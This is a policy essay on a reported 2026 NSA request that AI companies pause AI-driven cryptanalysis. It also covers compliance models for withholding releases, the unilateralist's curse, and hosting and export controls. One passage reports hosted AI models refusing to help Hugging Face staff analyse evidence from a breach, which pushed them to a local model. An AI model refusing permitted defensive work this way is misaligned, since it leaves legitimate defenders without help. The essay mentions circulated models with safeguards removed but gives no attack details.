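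VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

In October, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the release worried some of the world's best-known cryptographers. One of the two people who spoke to Reuters said that Anthropic's code-breaking research has been on hold since that month. Both said that Google's nearly stopped in November.

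The first public sign of a pause came on 30 November. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies did not see "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed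 the call to upgrade. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

A day later The New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of the newspaper's report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made its request some weeks earlier and wanted any further research confined to a small team that worked closely with it.

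Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own version in a joint statement that each published on 5 December. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government. Axios and Reuters published their accounts of the request the next day.

### What the companies and agencies have confirmed

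The 5 December statement confirms the discoveries and the private reports but does not mention a pause. The three agencies have confirmed that companies disclosed discoveries to them, but not that anyone asked the companies to stop the research. Google has joined the public call for better encryption without confirming that it found anything.

News reports with unnamed sources are the only evidence for the request, the dates of the pauses and the claim that talks began in the summer. The New York Times, Axios and Reuters all describe a request, so there probably was one, although the same few people may have spoken to more than one of these outlets.

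### Did all three companies comply?

According to Reuters, all three companies reported to have received the request paused the research. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all of them had. No one has published a list of the companies the NSA approached, so there may have been others.

The two accounts may differ because "pause" can mean several things. If the NSA asked companies to let only a small approved team continue the research, a company that did so would have complied, but an outsider could fairly say that its research had continued. The joint statement also uses the present tense: "We test our models' cryptographic capabilities." The companies might therefore have stopped searching for new attacks while still checking what each new model could do.

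Anthropic also published cryptanalysis during its reported pause, releasing papers on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. It had first shown them to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. The work may have been finished before October. Its publication suggests that the request did not cover every result, or that the government was content for this work to be published.

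### What the public learned, and who decided

The public knows that the undisclosed weaknesses lie in the mathematics rather than in faulty software, and that they do not affect the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which codes are weaker, or how or exactly when their models found the flaws. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when", which describes a joint decision but does not show who would have had the final say if they had disagreed.

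Some other companies know more than the public does. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that officials or companies had briefed his firm and that he could not yet share all the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main basis of today's internet encryption. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. If they spoke, they would risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers.

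The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December. NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised to retire older ones on a faster timetable, but named no algorithms. Soghoian points out that the reassurance seems to refer to Anthropic's published lattice papers, so it is unclear what NIST thinks of the secret findings.

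Experts therefore looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. It told operators of sensitive systems to remove several cryptographic methods that the government had never approved for those systems, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of familiar methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

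Cryptographers call a code broken when an attack takes substantially less work than the code's designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A new attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. This would explain how the companies could have found real weaknesses without, in VandeHei's account, cracking encryption.

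If Valsorda is right, the secret was partly out within two days. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, because an attacker can learn which codes to study from advice about which codes to replace. Georgy Flerov made a similar inference in 1942 from the absence of published papers on fission.

### The case for the pause

The government publicly argues that systems need time to upgrade. In their joint statement, the NSA and its partners say that criminals and foreign adversaries will inevitably use advanced AI, so companies and the government must strengthen encryption together before that happens. The longer it takes for a working attack to appear, the more systems can switch to stronger encryption.

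Delay matters even more for messages that people have already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. A bank can protect next year's messages by changing its software, but it cannot re-encrypt a copy that a foreign agency recorded last year. Delay protects the secrets in that copy only if they stop mattering before a practical attack arrives.

Officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, who notes that the companies largely police their own security. A pause reduces this risk because a spy cannot steal an attack that nobody has worked out, but it does not protect discoveries already on the companies' computers. For those, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access and tightened security around their most capable models.

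Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security. In a podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and a special case. Reuters quotes him as saying that who sees such work, and when, is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". His support carries some weight because his own researchers had to stop work. But his description of the decision as the government's is hard to reconcile with a request that companies are free to refuse.

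The secrecy around the pause weakened the argument that it gave organizations time to upgrade. Until 2 December, only the government and a few companies knew of a new reason to hurry. A hospital that planned to upgrade in 2029 had no reason to move sooner, so the first two months of Anthropic's pause did little for it. Once the warning was public, Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, also fell sharply.

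### Lost time and foreign researchers

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that by some estimates Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a Chinese company working steadily on code-breaking could have made up about two-thirds of the gap. This is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic stopped only one line of research and could resume it with the better models it had built in the meantime. But 90 days is very short compared with the time an upgrade takes. If the American companies made their discoveries by the end of August, a rival 90 days behind could have made them by the end of November, before the public had heard any warning.

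The pause also stopped people who wanted to find weaknesses in order to fix them. Both sources told Reuters that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One complained that the leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when everyone was worrying about old codes. The closest Anthropic or OpenAI has come to criticising the pause in public is their joint statement, which defended research into weaknesses as best practice in cryptography. The statement also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

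Besides losing time, some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to see their own work if the government classifies it, according to one source. The secrecy order of 1987 put Adi Shamir in a similar position, but he had already lectured on his invention in several countries. A researcher at an AI company may have no copy of the work outside the company's computers.

Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The history of cryptography suggests he is right in the long run, but a secret can last for years when few people are able to rediscover it. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about sixteen years. AI will probably shorten that time, because a company that buys enough chips and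 trains a strong model no longer needs to employ one of the world's few great code-breakers.

Soghoian raises a different objection in his own article. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that everyone else would want to repair. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. If it did, he argues, it could have warned the public earlier and avoided an expensive rush to upgrade that may itself knock important systems offline. There is no evidence that it knew, and its call for an immediate upgrade shows that it wants at least the government's own systems repaired. But Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on mathematics.

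### MiniMax's attacks

On 20 November, while Anthropic's and Google's research was reportedly on hold, the Chinese company MiniMax announced that one of its AI models had broken a series of codes. The model produced the first practical attacks on several designs submitted to past NIST competitions. It also attacked schemes from recent academic papers and solved dozens of previously unsolved public challenge problems.

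MiniMax kept the model for internal use but released its papers and code. In one public challenge the company recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them for problems with no published solution, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). None of the work shows an attack on a mainstream standard such as RSA, so it posed little direct danger to the public.

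It does show that Soghoian's prediction had partly come true before he made it. No report suggests that the NSA approached MiniMax, so the company appears to be a holdout because it was never asked. It is unclear whether MiniMax could find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, because breaking a rejected design is usually easier than weakening one that experts have attacked for decades.

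MiniMax explained that it chose code-breaking because an attack either recovers the secret or fails, which gives a clear measure of how well a model reasons. This suggests that other AI companies will follow, and that they may do so even if they have no interest in reading anybody's messages. MiniMax's researchers drew many of their problems from CryptanalysisBench, a test built by researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere that includes 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack.

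### Models held back before release

The NSA's influence apparently extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several models, and that it is not entirely clear why it keeps this quiet. He suggests that the agency's hidden role almost certainly helped Clayton, who oversees the NSA, become head of Trump's task force on advanced AI.

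VandeHei does not name the models, date the decisions or say what "rejected" meant. Officials might have forbidden a launch, or raised a concern that the company then chose to address. He calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency.

If his report is correct, it helps explain why the companies agreed so readily to the pause. A delayed launch can cost an AI company far more than pausing code-breaking research for two months. A company with a model awaiting the NSA's verdict would have good reason to stay on good terms with the agency, even if no official ever linked the verdict to the pause.

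### Clearances, limits on users and a first look

The NSA is now considering firmer rules and has shared its proposals with the companies, according to the two people who spoke to Reuters. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The agency would also see any significant code-breaking result first.

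Much of this would formalise what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. They gave the government an early look at their findings, though no rule required it. They also say they are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used codes. A rule would bind less willing companies, and would still bind these two if they changed their minds.

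Limits on users are hard to draw well because an engineer checking a bank's encryption and a thief planning to defeat it may ask a model the same question. The limits would also have little effect on models whose weights people have already downloaded.

The clearances would be the largest change. The government often requires them for private employees who do secret work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the research for American staff. The government would decide who could take part, but the companies would still own the models and do the work, so calling this nationalising the research, as Soghoian does, overstates the proposal as reported.

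Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, has traditionally controlled cryptography exports. Mandatory clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the export controls of the 1990s.

### How the 2026 request differs from the 1981 procedure

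The table compares the voluntary review of 1981 with the 2026 request and the proposed rules, as journalists have described them.

| | 1981 procedure | 2026 request | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed it | A committee of academics and one NSA official | The NSA, in private | The NSA, which has shown the companies its proposals |
| Who it covers | Authors in subjects the NSA lists | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | AI companies, perhaps others |
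| What the NSA wants | Finished manuscripts | A halt to research, except by a small team | Clearances, limits on users and a first look at findings |
| When the NSA sees a result | At the same time as a journal | While the work is under way | Before others do |
| Delay | None required | No announced end | Unknown |
| Who decides on publication | The author | The companies, in consultation with the government | Unknown |
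| Appeal | An advisory panel of five | None reported | None reported |
| Openness | Public from the start | Secret until journalists reported it | Known only from unnamed sources |

The 2026 request interfered with research far more than the 1981 scheme, under which even the few authors whom the NSA asked for changes could continue their work. The request reportedly brought a line of research nearly to a halt at three leading AI companies.

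The 2026 request was also much easier to deliver than the one in the early 1980s, when the NSA had to reach researchers through their professional societies. This time it could speak directly to three companies, whose managers could tell their staff to stop. This advantage will last only as long as few other companies have models good enough for code-breaking research.

The NSA also had less persuading to do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses themselves and alerted the agency. The academics on the 1981 committee had to accept without evidence that the danger was real. Outside cryptographers are now in the same position, because they must judge a danger they are not allowed to examine.

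In 2026 the NSA began by asking for voluntary cooperation, got most of what it wanted, and was drafting rules within about two months. Around 1980 it had turned to voluntary requests only after failing to get the law it wanted. When George Davida dissented from the committee's report, he feared that such requests would lead to rules.

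## How much compliance is enough, and what raises it?

How much compliance is enough depends mainly on how many groups could release the same thing. For a 95 percent chance that none of five groups releases it, each must have about a 99 percent chance of complying. With twenty groups, each must have about a 99.7 percent chance. Persuasion rarely works that well, so a request to a large field can usually delay a release but not prevent it. The people asking can improve their chances by requesting a short pause, giving reasons that developers can check, or going through the few organisations that control publication.

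### The chance that nobody releases

Suppose N groups can release a model, and each independently agrees to withhold it with probability c. The chance that all of them withhold it is c multiplied by itself N times:

chance that nobody releases = c^N

If c is 90 percent, this comes to 59 percent for five groups and 12 percent for twenty.

| Each group's chance of complying | 2 groups | 5 groups | 7 groups | 20 groups |
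|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 21% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 48% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| 99.74% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Two groups were doing the crucial fission experiment in 1939, and at least seven companies publish strong open-weight models today. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers in the early 1980s. If 36 people could each have released the same result, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of complying with a request to withhold it, the result would have stayed private only about 2 percent of the time.

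The last row of the table allows one refusal in about 390 requests, or 0.26 percent. Nobody could know in advance that a field was that reliable. Even if developers had agreed to 1,000 similar requests in a row, the true refusal rate could still plausibly be 0.3 percent, which is slightly too high for twenty groups.

Real groups also differ in how willing they are to comply. Suppose four groups each comply with probability 99 percent and a fifth with probability 54 percent. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance that nobody releases is 52 percent, compared with 59 percent if all five groups comply with probability 90 percent. Making the four cooperative groups certain to comply would raise that chance only to 54 percent, but moving the reluctant group from 54 to 64 percent would raise it to 61 percent. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on the group least likely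 to agree.

### How long until the first release?

A request that eventually fails may still buy time. Suppose each group reaches a release decision λ times a year, at random moments, and goes against the request with probability 1 − c. Together the groups would then make Nλ(1 − c) releases a year, so

expected wait for the first release = 1 / (Nλ(1 − c)) years

If each group makes one decision a year and complies 90 percent of the time, the expected wait until the first refusal is two years with five groups and six months with twenty. Raising compliance to 95 percent halves the refusals and so doubles the wait, the same effect as halving the number of groups.

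A few long waits pull these averages up. Half the time, the first release would come within about 17 months for five groups and about four months for twenty. Some of the delay might also have happened without the request. If half of all decisions would have gone against release without it, perhaps for commercial reasons, the first release from five groups would have come after about five months anyway, so the request would have added about 19 months rather than the full two years.

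### Can defenders use the time?

A delay reduces harm only if somebody uses it to prepare. Suppose defenders need a year on average to put protection in place, and finish at a random time. They will finish before the first release two times in three if the average wait for that release is two years, but only one time in three if it is six months.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies a more deliberate arrangement, in which a developer gives selected defenders a model first and publishes it t years later. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of d a year and attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of a year, written *a*, the chance that protection comes before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is

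d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t))

If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because the attackers usually win long before the year is up. In Commey's illustration, which assumes much faster defenders and slower attackers, the same head start works about 70 percent of the time. It is therefore hard to judge a delay's value from its length without estimating both speeds.

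Withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. A spy agency may steal the model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital has to wait. In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Hugging Face ran into a related problem after the break-in of July 2026. Its staff asked hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines. If Z.ai had agreed to withhold the weights of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have needed another model.

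These examples do not settle whether withholding is a good policy. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Permanent controlled access was best in 18 percent, and giving defenders a head start was best in 31 percent. But the assumptions are illustrative rather than measured, and widening their range changed these percentages a great deal.

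Some evidence suggests that defenders use early access. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes two projects, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, that let leading security firms and researchers use advanced models to search important open-source software for flaws. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. AI tools probably found many of them, though nobody had confirmed this. Finding a flaw does not by itself protect users, because attackers can also read the disclosure and many users are slow to install repairs. That month the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to pass such findings to defenders, but Commey notes that it gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

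### Shared reasons, new entrants and theft

The formulas assume that groups decide independently, but they usually don't, because they read the same evidence and talk to one another. Suppose a warning to twenty groups is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each group complies with probability 99 percent if it is strong and 81 percent if it is weak. Average compliance is still 90 percent, but the chance that nobody releases is 42 percent, up from 12 percent when groups decide independently. The chance rises because refusals tend to occur together when the warning is weak, rather than being spread across nearly every attempt.

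The same dependence affects how long a release is delayed. A group that agreed last year for a good reason will probably agree again this year, while one that rejected the reason will soon refuse. The expected delay may therefore be much longer than the formula gives when the reason is strong, and much shorter when it is weak.

The number of groups that can build the same model also grows as computing gets cheaper and methods spread, as happened with GPT-2 within months. If five groups become ten after a year and twenty after two, the expected wait at 90 percent compliance falls from two years to about 13 months. To keep the risk constant, each group would have to become half as likely to refuse every time the number of groups doubled.

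Some groups that could release the research will never be asked to withhold it. If eighteen of twenty groups are asked and all agree, but the other two each independently have a 50 percent chance of publishing, the chance that nobody publishes is only 25 percent. OpenAI had this problem in 2019, when it was searching for people like the Brown students but never answered the students' messages.

Finally, weights can be stolen or leaked even if no one decides to publish them. Commey adds up the rates of all the ways an attacker might get a model, including theft, leaks and foreign releases. With five groups and 90 percent compliance, the expected wait until weights first get out is two years. Adding a theft or leak every four years on average shortens that to 16 months, and even perfect compliance would then extend it to only four years.

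### The unilateralist's curse

Groups that are neither greedy nor careless may also refuse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a harmful release is likely even when every group cares only about the common good. They named this problem the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the prize is worth.

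In their model, each group estimates how much good a release would do and releases if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the release is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group will mistake the release for a good one whenever its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time, so c is about 84 percent. The typical group judges correctly, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic one, so the chance that at least one group releases is about 50 percent with four groups and 97 percent with twenty.

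One of their examples is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the explanation in the late 1970s. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was dangerous because it kept the public out of the debate. Bostrom and colleagues claim that the magazine's opinion was enough to end the secret, but they do not claim that the opinion was wrong.

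A group can reduce the problem without talking to anyone. If it wants to release something that other capable groups have kept private, it should suspect that its own estimate of the release's value has the largest error. In a version of the model where releases are as likely to be good as bad, two groups do best if each releases only when its estimate exceeds 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to about 1.

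Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the groups able to act take a majority vote and all accept the result. Under their assumptions, five groups acting separately would release the harmful model 58 percent of the time. A majority of the five would vote to release it only 3 percent of the time, because at least three groups would have to make the same mistake.

A vote would work less well among AI companies. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent and equally likely to favour or oppose release, but most open-weight developers have commercial reasons to publish, so a majority might sincerely approve a harmful release. Bostrom and colleagues recognise a similar bias, since a group that thought a technology was a bad idea may never have learned to build it and would then have no vote. They consider letting everyone affected take part, which would be fairer but much harder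 to organise privately within a few days.

### Does deference suppress useful work?

People have often made progress by ignoring their colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, bases its case against the whole idea on that concession.

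Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that scholars in earlier centuries were probably too obedient for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone helped them. Modern science, by contrast, rewards originality and being first. This is plausible, but they don't count good and bad unilateral acts, which would be hard to do.

In their model, a majority vote can block useful releases. Suppose a release would be slightly useful, with a true value of +0.25. If five groups act separately, at least one will almost certainly release it, but a majority vote would reject it about a third of the time. Losing one slightly useful paper matters little. The danger is greater when the voters share a prejudice, because they may reject something very valuable.

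Requests can also create the opposite problem by blocking good releases. Suppose a developer withholds a model whenever any of ten colleagues objects. If the release is good, with a true value of +1, each colleague has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so at least one will object 82 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. Connor Leahy's principle of respecting any sincere safety concern would have this effect if developers followed it strictly. High compliance is therefore worth having only if someone filters the requests first.

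### Publication norms, 2019–2026

After GPT-2, several researchers and organisations proposed shared rules for deciding what to publish. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe listed factors to weigh, such as whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could use it to fix weaknesses. That year NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors to discuss their work's possible social effects. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, recommended that laboratories consider harmful uses earlier in a project and that conferences review risky papers separately. These measures suited papers better than model weights, because a conference that rejects a paper cannot stop its authors from uploading the model.

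More recent proposals, such as the tiered release that *Beyond the Binary* recommends, focus on timing and access. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure. At the delayed level, researchers announce at once that the work exists and why they are holding it back, then release the code or data after a fixed period. They would get credit immediately, which was also the purpose of Victor Weisskopf's 1939 proposal to fission researchers. However, rivals would learn from the announcement that the work can be done.

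Commey proposes that a developer write a memo before each release decision. It would name the people who might misuse or benefit from the model, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and list the events that would reopen the decision, such as a comparable foreign release. Such a memo would help with private requests because the person asking could challenge a particular estimate instead of arguing about openness in general, and both sides would know when the reason for waiting no longer applied.

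None of this has become standard practice. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half withheld their code or prompts, so restraint is common even without a request. But only 44 percent of the papers that withheld material acknowledged that their work could be misused, compared with 70 percent of those that released it, and none of the papers that withheld material contained a concrete precaution besides withholding. Many of these researchers may have kept their code private out of habit or for commercial reasons, and they could start releasing it as soon as sharing became useful to them.

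### Reviewers, reasons, deadlines and appeals

Developers seem to comply more when they are given a reason they can check than when the person asking has high status. Leahy kept to his plan despite OpenAI's prestige, then changed it because of an argument from someone with no authority over him. Shared reasons also lead groups to make the same decision, which helps when there are many groups.

When a full explanation would spread the danger, an expert reviewer whom both sides trust can read the details and vouch for them. Gregory Breit's committee did this for fission papers in 1940. Developers have less reason to believe a reviewer who works for a competitor or for an agency that benefits from secrecy. If every group relies on the same reviewer, that reviewer's mistakes will affect them all.

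A request for a short delay can prevent more releases during that period than an open-ended request, if more groups comply with it. Suppose twenty groups each make one release decision a year, and 90 percent of decisions comply with an open-ended request. The chance of getting through the next six months without a release is about 37 percent. If a request limited to six months raised compliance to 99 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much a deadline raises compliance, but the biologists of 1974 and the influenza researchers of 2012 both accepted short pauses. When the six months end, the people asking will need either a defence in place or a new reason for delay.

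An appeal might prevent some leaks by giving an unhappy author another way to object. The Xerox reviewer who leaked Ralph Merkle's paper was worried about the restriction and had no independent panel to consult. But the evidence is thin. The NSA's 1981 scheme offered an appeal panel from the start, and nothing shows that authors submitted more papers because of it.

### Funding and early access

An offer of help can make a developer more willing to agree, because it offsets what the developer loses by waiting. OpenAI's research partners accepted strict publication terms in 2019 because they wanted access to GPT-2. A company with a strong closed model could make a similar offer today by letting a smaller developer use that model to test a planned release. The smaller developer would gain a valuable tool, and the tests would produce evidence about the danger.

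Paying people not to publish is riskier. A payment may satisfy the five groups that can release a model now, but it also rewards a sixth for learning to build one. Funding for defensive work avoids this because the recipient earns it by repairing something. Commey suggests tying a defenders' head start to tested patches and protected systems instead of a date. The delay would then not end before defenders had used it, but a developer would need protection against defenders who never finished.

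### Hosting sites

Breit could control American fission papers because almost all of them passed through a few journals. Many open-weight models similarly pass through Hugging Face. The site cannot stop a company from training a model, but it can make the model harder to find by removing the file.

Hugging Face has used this power sparingly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may make the company less willing to restrict uploads, since free models help Nvidia sell chips.

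Removal also comes late. Breit's editors saw a paper before their readers did, but a model may have been copied thousands of times before a hosting site reacts. A site could hold very capable models for a few days before making them public, but developers might then upload them elsewhere. A milder option is to gate downloads. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a gate on Hugging Face that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. This may discourage casual troublemakers, but it will not stop someone who is willing to lie or who gets the file from a friend.

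Companies that run models for other people have more control, at least over the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to Commey, so most users need somebody else's computers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the model's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. These businesses can watch for misuse and cut off customers. By September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would persuade American hosts quickly, but would not affect a host in another country or an attacker with 64 chips.

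### Export controls

Law can back a request by penalising refusal, which makes each group more likely to comply, and by reducing the number of groups free to release at all. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For example, a licence rule can stop a model from being uploaded, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

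American law currently does little to support requests about open weights. The White House's AI framework relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, works through the government's own purchasing, and that a ban on downloads may not be lawful. In July, officials spoke of sanctions and new trade restrictions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models. By mid-October they had imposed none over those accusations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

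As supporters of tougher rules point out, reviews achieve little if a developer can fail one and publish anyway. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government must therefore ban models that fail. It quotes the usual objection, from the journalist Tony Peng, that published weights spread around the world in minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The article compares this to the argument against gun control that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. Peng is right about models that are already public, but his objection is weaker for a model that an American company has not yet released, because the company is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

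Export controls can also increase the number of groups able to release. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off two models was the first to treat a frontier AI model itself, rather than only the chips, as a controlled export, according to the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR). R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese companies with cheaper open-weight alternatives. The institute generally favours light regulation and does not measure the effect, but customers who lose a service without warning have a reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. Just Security warns that applying export controls to open weights would require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

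China's government has more influence over open weights than the American government does, because five of the seven leading developers are Chinese. If a rule in Beijing made all five withhold a dangerous model, only the two American companies would still need persuading. If each company that needs persuading has a 90 percent chance of complying, the rule would raise the chance that nobody releases the model from 48 to 81 percent.

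The rules China proposed on 16 October 2026 are much narrower than that. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies and the overseas deployment of models containing them. The rules exempt technology that is already public, let foreigners keep using Chinese models over the internet, and offer simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A successor to GLM-5.3 might therefore need a licence, although GLM-5.3 can't be recalled because its weights are already public.

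Beijing also has reasons to keep approving releases. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American limits on chip exports. But Chinese officials also worry about cyberattacks, and in September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A warning sent through that channel would have to persuade one government instead of five companies, and Chinese developers could not easily ignore its decision.

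## When is private pressure not to publish legitimate?

Private pressure not to publish is legitimate if the author knows the reason for the request and can refuse without punishment. A government can punish refusal and a competitor can profit from agreement, so both should also let the author appeal to someone independent, set a time limit and disclose the request later. The 2019 requests about GPT-2 came closer to this standard than the NSA's 2026 request did.

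### The case for asking privately

A private request leaves the decision with the author. If the person asking has misjudged the danger, the author can say so and publish, whereas an author who ignores a licensing officer may go to prison. The person asking has rights too, and a rule against urging colleagues to withhold their results would restrict what scientists may say to one another.

Asking privately also avoids drawing attention to the hazard. Pierce points out that a criminal trial for publishing secrets may reveal more than the original publication did. A civil suit can attract attention too. In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. The case made the article famous, and the government dropped it after another publication printed the information.

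Private persuasion is much faster than passing a law. When Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act in 1951, it put off deciding how secrecy orders should work in peacetime. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that Congress had still not decided. Connor Leahy gave 25 days' notice of his GPT-2 release, which was enough time for several conversations but not to pass a law.

### Accountability, appeals and secret evidence

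One objection to private requests is that nobody can hold the person making them to account. The Trump administration's talks with AI companies about code-breaking stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei, so voters and most legislators could not judge whether officials were asking for too much. Supporters can reply that the request may not need to stay secret for as long as the hazard does. The NSA's 1981 procedure was public from the start, although the papers it covered were not. An agency can announce that it has asked for a pause and name the general subject without describing the discovery.

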